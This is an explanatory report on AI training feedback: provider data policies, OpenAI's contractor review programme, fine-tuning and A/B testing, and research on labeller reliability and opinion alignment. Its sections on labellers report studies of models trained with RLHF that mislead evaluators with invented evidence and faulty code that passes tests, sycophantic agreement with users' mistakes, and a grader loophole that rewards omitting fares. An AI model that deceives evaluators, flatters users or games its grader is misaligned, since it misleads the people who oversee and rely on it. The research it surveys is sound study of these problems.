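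Before August 2025, Anthropic generally didn't train on Claude users' chats unless they submitted feedback or its safety systems flagged the conversation. On 28 August 2025, it announced that users of the Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training by 28 September, a deadline it later moved to 8 October. The choice covered new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Anthropic would keep data for five years if the user agreed and for 30 days otherwise.

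The notice to existing users had a prominent button for accepting the new terms, and below it a switch for training that was already on. Anyone who pressed the button without changing the switch agreed to have their chats used for training. Anthropic has more recently said that humans review chats from users who switch the setting on, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, but some of those users may only have left it on.

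### What a rating sends

OpenAI may train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if they have opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For example, if a user discusses a medical problem over thirty messages, then asks for a recipe in the same conversation and gives it a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the medical discussion too. Under a similar rule in its 2025 terms, Anthropic stored the whole related conversation for up to five years after a rating.

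Providers have a technical reason to collect the earlier messages in a conversation along with the rated answer. If a user asked at the start to avoid nuts, they may dislike a recipe at the end because it contains them, and a trainer who can't see that request could draw the wrong conclusion from the rating. But few people would expect one click on a rating to share their earlier messages too.

The thumbs-down button in the API Playground sends somewhat less. If an organisation has turned on feedback sharing, its members can use the button to send their comments with the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files. OpenAI doesn't describe a thumbs-up button for this form. The reports can show OpenAI where its models fail but not how often, because satisfied customers send nothing.

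### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox (2026) drew on leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, sometimes with the whole conversation. He had seen instruction guides, internal messages, the rating system and real prompts.

The reviewer reads the user's prompt, writes a summary of what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. The summary addresses a weakness of the InstructGPT data, which did not show when a labeller had misread a request. If a reviewer writes that a shop owner wants an advertisement, a colleague can question that assumption.

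The reviewers' dashboard may show a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, including what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live. This can help a reviewer judge an answer to "Which school should my son apply to?", but it also makes the person easier to recognise.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises the 404 Media report, gives more detail on the criteria. Reviewers look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and stock phrases typical of AI writing. They also mark down answers in which ChatGPT pretends to have a human life, such as those beginning "as a chef, I like to...". One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. The work paid more than $50 an hour, over three times the $15 reported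 for an OpenAI contractor in 2023.

One guide asks for "accurate assistance", but reviewers don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so a polished answer with a wrong date could get an excellent rating. Other teams may check facts, but these ratings alone are much better evidence about tone and understanding of the request than about truth.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it passes conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. The dashboard also leaves out usernames. OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. In its description of Privacy Filter, it warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too little or too much, especially from short texts. Removing a name may not be enough if the user also mentions being the only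 vet on a small island. If the filter removes too much, the reviewer may no longer be able to tell whether the answer was good.

Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they told it, which suggests they didn't expect another person to read it. According to Constantin, 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page.

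On a current help page, OpenAI says that a limited number of authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It also mentions sending selected content to providers for "data annotation", and asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. The list of vendors in its main US privacy policy includes hosting companies, customer service firms and payment processors, but nobody whose job is to rate chats. A user who read only the policy would learn that OpenAI trains on conversations and shares data with vendors, but would have to infer that vendors may review the conversations.

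Constantin argues that European law requires OpenAI to inform users from the moment it collects a conversation. She cites a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must inform people of who will receive their data, even if the recipient can't identify them. On that reasoning, OpenAI can't avoid the duty by removing names before contractors see the text. The court did not decide whether a help page is sufficient notice. Google informs users more directly, with a line in its Gemini app saying that humans review some saved chats.

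In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled people about their privacy by letting outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### How an API customer tunes its own copy

A business that keeps its data out of OpenAI's general training can still use the data to adapt a model for itself. OpenAI promises to reserve a fine-tuned model for the customer that tuned it and not to use that model to train others, according to its enterprise privacy page as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI keeps the training files until the customer deletes them. The tuned model runs on OpenAI's servers, and the customer can't move it elsewhere.

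Providers have offered three kinds of tuning:

| Kind of tuning | What the customer supplies | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Prompts with good answers | A consistent format, tone or procedure |
| Preference | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | Qualities that are easier to recognise than to define |
| Reinforcement | Prompts and a grader that scores answers | Tasks whose results a program or another model can check |

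OpenAI opened supervised tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, added preference tuning based on DPO in December 2024, and released reinforcement tuning for its o4-mini reasoning model in May 2025. OpenAI's data-sharing page still lists a discount for customers who share data from reinforcement tuning. Anthropic offered supervised tuning of Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud service from 2024. Google stopped offering tuning through the Gemini API in May 2025 but kept it on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses.

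Such changes make the customer's records more valuable than any one tuned model. A provider can retire the underlying model, and the customer then has to tune a new one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview, for example, lasted only from 27 February to 14 July 2025. A company can repeat the tuning on a new model if it has kept its prompts, corrections and tests.

Suppose the travel company's assistant gives 20,000 answers a day. For each one, the company logs the traveller's question, the earlier conversation, any fares or booking records that the software gave the model, the answer, and the versions of the model and instructions that produced it. Without the booking records, nobody can later tell whether the model invented a departure time or copied a wrong one from the database. The company also needs a lawful basis for keeping these logs, because its agreement with OpenAI doesn't determine its obligations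 to travellers.

If travellers rate one answer in 100, the company gets 6,000 ratings in a 30-day month. If 10% are negative, 600 are thumbs-down. The 5,400 liked answers are easier to use because the company can train on them directly as demonstrations. But the model already produces such answers, so training on them teaches it little, and any that were liked only for sounding pleasant will reinforce its tendency to write that way.

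The 600 failures are more informative, but staff need to sort through them before using them. They might find that 150 travellers were angry about the airline's baggage fees, which the assistant had explained correctly. Training against those answers would teach the model to hide bad news. Staff can write better answers for the other 450. Each rewrite can be used as a demonstration for supervised tuning, or as the preferred answer in a pair, with the original as the rejected one.

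The company can also get pairs from edits. If its human agents use the assistant to draft emails, each draft and the version the agent sends form a pair at no extra cost. But some edits use information that isn't in the prompt. For example, an agent may have changed the travel date because the customer had just phoned. A model trained to prefer the edited email learns to make up dates. The company should drop such edits or add the missing information to the prompt.

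Ratings alone don't give the company pairs, but it can generate a second answer to a rated question and ask staff to choose the better one. A method such as KTO could use the ratings directly, but the company would need a service that supports the method or a downloadable model it could train itself.

For reinforcement tuning, the company might write a grader that checks each fare in an answer against the booking system. The model generates many answers and learns from their scores. If the grader only penalises wrong fares, the model can score well by giving no fares. The grader therefore also has to check that the answer includes the fares the traveller asked for, and staff have to read samples from the tuned model to look for other loopholes.

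Published results show that tuning can help customers, though nearly all of these results come from the companies that sell it. In April 2024, OpenAI reported that SK Telecom, a Korean telephone company, had raised satisfaction scores for customer service conversations from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5 by tuning GPT-4 with OpenAI's help. The job site Indeed had tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write explanations of job recommendations, which let it cut costs by shortening its prompts by 80%. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that preference tuning had raised the accuracy of Rogo, an assistant for financial analysts, from 75% to over 80% on Rogo's own test, with gains on queries where supervised tuning had worked poorly.

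These figures measure different things, and a seller has little reason to publish failures. The figures don't show what share of customers benefit, or how much of each gain a better prompt would have achieved without tuning. In the InstructGPT tests, adding a prefix to GPT-3's prompt achieved part of the gain. The travel company should therefore compare its tuned model with the original model given the best instructions it can write.

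### Testing on held-out cases

Before training, the company sets aside some travellers' conversations to use only for testing, splitting the data by traveller much as OpenAI split its InstructGPT data by customer. It can also test whether the model handles new routes and fares by using conversations from after the training period.

Staff then compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on the win rate is nearly 6 percentage points, so a result of 54% is inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, the company needs about 780 prompts. It should also keep a separate set of cases that the model must not get wrong, such as visa rules and refund deadlines, because the average can improve even when the model makes a few serious errors.

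This test still measures the judgment of staff. To find out whether the new model serves travellers better, the company needs an A/B test, which randomly assigns each traveller to the old or the new model. Travellers should stay with the same model throughout, since someone who switches halfway through a conversation would be reacting to both.

### How many ratings an A/B test needs

Suppose the company hopes that tuning will reduce the share of thumbs-down among rated answers from 10% to 9%. Chance alone will make the two groups differ a little. By convention, the company might accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of rated answers needed in each group is then approximately:

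n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.09, while 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80%. The squared sum is about 7.85, the expression in square brackets is 0.1719 and the squared difference is 0.0001. This gives about 13,500 ratings per group, or 14,000 with a small allowance. Since travellers rate only one answer in 100, each group must receive 1.4 million answers.

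| Fall in thumbs-down | Rated answers per group | Total answers per group | Duration at 20,000 answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 9% | 14,000 | 1.4 million | 140 days |
| From 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 320,000 | 32 days |
| From 10% to 5% | 430 | 43,000 | 4 to 5 days |

The formula squares the difference, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of ratings the test needs. The travel company can detect a large improvement within a week, but by the time it has confirmed a small one, the provider may have released a new model. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so OpenAI could collect the same number of ratings in less than a day.

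The formula also assumes that every rating is independent. If each rater leaves three ratings and those ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the company needs 1.6 times as many ratings, or about 22,000 per group. It also shouldn't check the results every morning and stop at the first significant difference, because each extra check raises the probability of a false positive.

Even a large test can mislead if the new model changes who gives ratings. Suppose 100,000 answers from the old model attract 1,000 ratings, of which 100 are thumbs-down. The new model has a warmer tone, which leads another 111 satisfied travellers to press thumbs-up. The thumbs-down share of ratings falls from 10% to 9%, although just as many travellers are unhappy. Thumbs-down per answer served would show no change, at 100 per 100,000 for both models. Detecting a one-tenth fall in that measure takes about 1.5 million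 answers per group, only slightly more than before. The company can also compare completed bookings, refund requests and calls to human agents, which don't depend on anyone pressing a rating button.

### Designing the feedback form

A form that attracts more ratings shortens the test. If travellers rated five answers in 100 instead of one, the 140-day test would take 28 days. The extra ratings help only if the form makes clear what people are rating. A thumbs-down could refer to a false statement, a slow reply, a misunderstood question or an expensive flight. If the form lists those choices under "What was wrong with this answer?", the company can send false statements to the staff who correct answers and keep complaints about prices out of the training data.

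The form can also ask what the traveller was trying to do, which Project Lily's reviewers otherwise have to infer from the text. One optional line, such as "I wanted to change only the return flight", may be enough to turn an ambiguous complaint into a usable correction. Each added question will probably reduce the number of responses, so it makes sense to record the rating before asking for details.

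Ratings from a permanent button come mostly from people with strong feelings. To estimate how satisfied travellers are in general, the company can also invite a random sample to rate an answer, and check how many of them respond. Right after an answer, a traveller can judge whether it was clear, but may not learn until the airport whether it was correct. A second question after the trip would catch some of those errors, if the company has kept the booking linked to the conversation. The form should also state, next to the button, how much of that conversation will be sent with a rating and who may read it.

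## How far paid labellers' judgments can be trusted (2023–2026)

A provider has more control over labellers than over users. It can test labellers before hiring them, give them written rules, put the same question to several of them and dismiss those who do poor work. Developers therefore came to use labels to judge models as well as to train them. Since 2023, researchers have found errors that this control doesn't remove, because careful labellers tend to make the same ones.

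### What agreement can show

InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, that each labeller picks it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The agreement formula used for InstructGPT, p² + (1 − p)², then puts p at about 0.84. A majority of three is right if at least two of them are:

majority of three = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

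With five labellers the figure is 97%. If these assumptions held, a provider could reach almost any accuracy by paying for more labels.

But the agreement formula has a second solution, p = 0.16, in which each labeller is wrong 84% of the time. Such labellers also agree on 73% of pairs, and a majority of three is wrong 93% of the time. This is implausible for a whole data set, but it can happen on pairs in which the worse answer looks better.

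Suppose that 20% of pairs are misleading in this way, and each labeller has only a 30% chance of getting them right. On the other 80%, each labeller is right 87% of the time. Two labellers then agree 73.5% of the time, almost the same as before, but a single labeller is right only 76% of the time and a majority of three 81%. A very large panel gets all the ordinary pairs right and all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. The provider can't tell from the agreement rate which situation it is in.

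### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for an error that labellers share. They hired native English speakers with perfect approval records through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. One group gave 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked ten types of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

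Labellers might care less about facts, or they might not notice the mistakes. To find out which, the researchers had models write another 1,500 texts, some under hidden instructions to sound authoritative and some to sound cautious and uncertain. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The labellers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in the authoritative texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

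Inattention doesn't explain this well. When the researchers tested labellers by showing them an answer to a different question, they rated it below the proper answer over 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression had apparently affected their judgment of the details.

The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing for. The evidence that training on overall quality scores makes models more confident is weaker still. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score, which is consistent with an effect of training, but the models also differed in many other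 ways.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a later study of people working with language models, similarly found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. All three can hide factual errors, and a model can increase them without checking any facts.

### Answers that agree with the reader

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether labellers' choices encourage it. They used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public data set in which paid workers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's stated views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the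 workers' choices from these features.

A model that predicted labellers' preferences from features of the responses was right about 71% of the time on new comparisons, roughly as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors that a response would be preferred, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

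In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and generated two kinds of answer to someone who believed them. One corrected the person and explained why. The other agreed persuasively, and was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. When they chose the other answer, it was because they couldn't tell which was true, not because it flattered them, since they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

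The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 also scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. Across the whole set, it scored the sycophantic answer above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so labellers' preferences can't be the only cause.

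Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, used an AI grader to assess the user's claim as well as the answers. The grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. The study covered HH-RLHF and two newer sources: Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment, for which labellers in five countries compared answers.

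| Source | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's voters, 3.4 among HH-RLHF's paid workers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Here the voters, who were judging answers to their own questions, favoured unwarranted agreement much more than the paid labellers did. The websites, prompts and models also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being the user.

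These results weaken the claim that labellers generally reward flattery, but the data may still do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. In 2025, models still readily agreed with users' mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises an experiment that tested seven families of models with remarks such as "I believe the answer is X". On average, the models agreed with mistaken beliefs 63.7% of the time.

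### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

If labellers accept persuasive errors, RLHF could teach a model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it, and another of the same size to write programs. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning.

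Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests. None of them knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
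|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories: votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more accurate. Evaluators also tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the story model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. After training, wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence, programs were harder to read, and faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

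In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that flaws in the training setup had produced much of this effect (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories so short that, in at least 86% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model's input didn't include the story. The language model therefore had no way to learn which answer was right, and could increase its reward only by making its answers sound right.

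When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full stories and other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. It stayed close to chance when they kept the newer model but cut the text again, which shows how much the missing text mattered. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but this problem is milder and undermines that result less.

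Wen's team told critics that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because people with little time can't check long documents either. This is true of some labelling work, but the paper had presented its setup as standard practice. Its results are good evidence that people can be misled by a model trained without access to the facts, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The risk is greatest where labellers can't check the answer, because a reward model trained on their choices then has the same problem as the paper's, which lacked the stories it needed to judge answers.

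### Why labellers disagree

The calculation at the start treated all disagreement between labellers as error. Researchers now usually distinguish disagreement that is noise from disagreement that is signal. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), noise includes lapses of attention and unclear instructions, while signal comes from people's beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that a model can learn systematic differences between labellers but not random ones. Whether the labeller could check the answer also matters to a provider.

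| Cause of disagreement | If the same person judges again | If more people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The choice often changes | Errors mostly cancel out |
| Inability to check | The choice may stay the same and still be wrong | Shared mistakes remain |
| Difference of taste | The choice usually stays the same | The split becomes clearer |

Careless labelling is common enough to matter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of its 972 judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. But a provider can't find careless labellers just by looking for disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked labellers' mouse movements to see how much of each answer they read, and found no link between reading less and disagreeing more. Two people who skim may notice the same headings and make the same choice.

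Most disagreement seems to have other causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two data sets of 10,000 and 12,000 comparisons, with three to five labellers for each. After setting aside cases in which people saw only slight differences, they found conflicting preferences in 39% of one set and 24% of the other. They then read samples of these conflicts to work out the reasons:

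| Reason for conflicting preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A conflict could have several causes, so the figures overlap, and the table leaves out some categories, such as refusals. Taste or an unclear request played a part in more than 75% of conflicts. The causes are the researchers' own interpretations, since they didn't ask the labellers. In one example, the two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and neither length is a mistake.

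Majority voting hides disagreement between labellers. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, the majority in a panel of three will choose it 65% of the time, and the majority in a very large panel will choose it almost always. A reward model trained on the majority's choices learns that short answers are simply better. Training on each person's vote separately should preserve the 60–40 split, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models trained this way still favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. They got better results with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which lets it represent disagreement.

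Sometimes a labeller has no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a person who had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They studied 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. In 57% of these, they judged that the text gave no reasonable basis for a preference. In another 32%, people seemed to have weighed different considerations each time. For example, one person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

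Safety judgments also varied with wording. The same study looked at ratings of how harmful requests were, including three pairs of requests with the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a labeller's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One labeller gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Less consistent labellers gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Removing these labellers changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. This link between consistency and harm scores may be partly an artefact, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent labellers would improve a reward model.

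Labellers' judgments are least stable when two answers are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on answers marked "much better". As models improve, more of their answers will presumably differ only slightly, so agreement could fall even if labellers are just as careful.

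### Pay, time limits and labellers who use AI

Paying existing labellers for accuracy may do little, though higher pay might attract better ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

Pay schemes can also encourage guessing. In the story experiment, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, so someone who guessed would earn $2.25 on average and someone who was right 75% of the time would earn $2.63. The extra 38 cents is a small reward for three minutes of reading. These evaluators used all their time anyway, but labellers trying to maximise their hourly pay may not.

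Short deadlines make some checks impossible. The correct answers to the story questions came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens. The full programming benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, but evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so their results don't show how much an extra minute would improve accuracy.

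Labellers can also save time by asking a chatbot to do the work. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. One person said colleagues did it "all the time". A contractor who admitted it shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Cox's report doesn't establish how common the practice is.

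To catch labellers who use AI, reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and tell them not to reveal why they suspect someone. These methods work best on written tasks, because a labeller who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends leaves no text to inspect.

Labellers' secret use of AI would be hard to detect from agreement figures, because it would probably raise them. If three labellers ask the same chatbot, the provider pays for three labels but gets roughly one opinion. Training on these labels would also pass the chatbot's preferences to the next model, including any fault that human judgment was supposed to correct.

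A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. In the simple calculation, if one label in ten were random, the accuracy of a majority of three would fall from 93% to 90%. If one labeller in ten always picked the answer they thought worse, it would fall to 87%. Extra labels can compensate for a few such people if the labellers act independently.

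### Screening, more labels and experts

Screening removes bots and people who don't read the task. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers kept the six people in each language whose labels best matched the researchers' own, then chose three by how long they had taken. Candidates for the Mandarin task also had to write a sentence by hand. Even so, a typical labeller's choices matched the others' only 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the group. Selecting people whose labels match the researchers' also favours people who think like them, which raises agreement whether or not the researchers are right.

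Screening didn't prevent the errors that Hosking and colleagues found, since their labellers had perfect approval records and nearly all passed the attention test. Screening can't easily remove inconsistent people either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Repeating some items during the work is a better test, though a person who makes the same mistake twice will still pass.

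Collecting several labels for each answer reduces careless errors, as the calculation predicts, and if the provider keeps the individual votes, it also shows where people's tastes differ. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgments as one way to reduce sycophancy. Combining judgments helps only on questions that most labellers would get right on their own. On misleading pairs, where each labeller has a 30% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 22% of the time.

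Experts can check claims that other people have to take on trust, which addresses the main weakness of a large panel. But they still need time and access to the facts. In the program experiment, evaluators experienced in Python accepted nearly half of the faulty programs from the trained model. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, describes human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended tasks, but notes that a second group of experts would give different numbers and that the first group may no longer be available when a new model comes out. Providers that update their models every few months would have to keep rehiring the same experts.

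### AI assistance and AI judges

A model could help labellers check an answer by criticising it, breaking the task into parts or writing tests for a program. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such tools on subtle, misleading errors, where labellers need them most. People also don't always correct the AI system they are supposed to be checking, as *Bias in the Loop* shows.

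An assistant may also miss the same flaws as the model it checks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested judge models on pairs of answers in which one had fixed a planted flaw and the other hadn't. The judges were less accurate on requests where they had failed to fix the flaw themselves. Assistance is therefore likely to help least on the hardest answers, unless the assistant uses outside evidence such as a source document or the result of running a program.

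Some providers have replaced part of the human labelling with AI judgments. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on people's choices about helpfulness and an AI model's choices about harmlessness. This approach is called constitutional AI, after the written principles that guide the AI model. It is fast, and the provider can revise a principle and relabel all the data without retraining human labellers.

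Recent AI judges agree with people fairly well. The team behind *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) asked people and two models to compare research ideas in 150 cases, allowing ties:

| Pair of judges | Same verdict | Verdicts not directly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 44% | 90% |
| A person and GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 90% |
| A person and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | 93% |

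Most of the disagreements involved one judge calling a tie. The models agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, although the figure for two people is uncertain by 14 points either way. A judge better than any single labeller would produce this pattern. In the earlier calculation, a perfect judge would agree with each labeller 84% of the time, while two labellers would agree only 73%. But a judge that always made the labellers' shared errors could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, a provider needs cases where it knows the right answer.

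AI judges also make errors. When the researchers reversed the order of the two ideas, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on significance and clarity only 72% to 76% of the time. Judging every pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties removes this effect, at twice the cost. Ratings of single items can be further off. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that people gave 88% of summaries full marks for fluency, while a version of Google's Gemini Flash gave full marks to 1%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the model's figure to 68%.

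Disagreement among people doesn't explain every mismatch between human scores and AI judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.97. The researchers also tested two judge models small enough to run locally, and concluded that variation among the people was unlikely to be the main cause of substantial disagreement between the models and the human scores. When people do disagree, AI judges may hide it. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even when people were divided, which penalised models for asking what an unclear request meant or for refusing an unsafe one.

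Written principles can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might lead an AI judge to reward agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges whose grading rules either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher under the rules that emphasised them. The effect was modest, and values picked at random changed the result in both directions. But an AI judge applies its rules to every answer, so a badly worded principle produces the same bias throughout the training data, and asking the same judge again won't reveal it.

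## Whose preferences the feedback represents (2023–2026)

Even careful labellers have their own tastes and opinions, so the feedback depends on whom the provider asks. Labellers and users may want different things, and the results affect a much larger group. If a traveller asks the travel company's assistant for a quiet district to stay in, the answer also affects the people who live there. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) use "stakeholders" to mean everyone a system affects. They argue that developers should ideally consider all stakeholders' preferences and, since nobody can ask them all, should choose a representative group.

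### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found a way to measure whose views a model's answers resemble. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. For each question, they recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and compared it with the share of Americans who had chosen that option, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. The score for a question with N options is:

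alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". Half of Americans choose the first option and half the second, while the model puts all its probability on the first. Half the answers would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the score is 0.83.

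The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any of the models was. Two OpenAI models show what changed with feedback. OpenAI trained davinci only to predict text, and trained text-davinci-003 further with RLHF:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
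| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group less well, and the best-matched groups changed from moderates and low earners to liberals and high earners. Much of the loss came from overconfidence, as it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, such as approval of Joe Biden. This matches even Democrats poorly, because they don't all agree.

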